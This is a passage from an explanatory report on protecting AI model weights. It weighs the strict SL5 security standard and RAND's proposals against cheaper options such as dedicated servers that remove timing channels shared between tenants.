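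Level 5 costs much more, although the SL5 standard does not estimate a price. The standard calls for windowless, shielded rooms with double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and visitors need an escort. Companies have to negotiate with chip makers years in advance, because a manufacturer cannot add the required protections to a finished chip. Researchers also lose time because every program must be tested and signed before it can use the weights.

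Most users of AI do not face an attacker who would justify dedicated machines. A company that runs a published model has no secret weights to protect, though it may still want to protect its customers' conversations. A company that has adapted such a model for its own business is more likely to face criminals or a dishonest employee than a state's highest-priority operation. A later RAND report on protecting AI research notes that the measures for its lower security levels are close to good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow.

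The stricter proposals mostly accept this objection. The SL5 standard applies only to models that a company has chosen for level 5 protection, and less dangerous models can run outside the enclaves. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for general use. The Foundation for American Innovation treats data centers that train the most advanced models as a separate class whose likely attackers include states and sophisticated insiders.

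A dedicated server in an ordinary data center is a reasonable compromise. It removes every timing channel between tenants in the table above, as well as the risk from another tenant's program running on the same GPU, and it needs no shielded building or new type of chip. For a company whose secret weights are its main asset, this should be the minimum wherever other tenants can run their own code. Sharing a server is easier to justify when the weights are public or would be cheap to replace, or when the company has reviewed all the code that runs beside them.

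The need for stronger protection may also grow. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, and he proposes a national effort to reach level 5. If he is right, today's servers could still be in use when criminal groups become able to carry out attacks that now require a state. A company can stop sharing servers at short notice if it has kept enough capacity to do so, but it cannot quickly add new protections to its accelerators.
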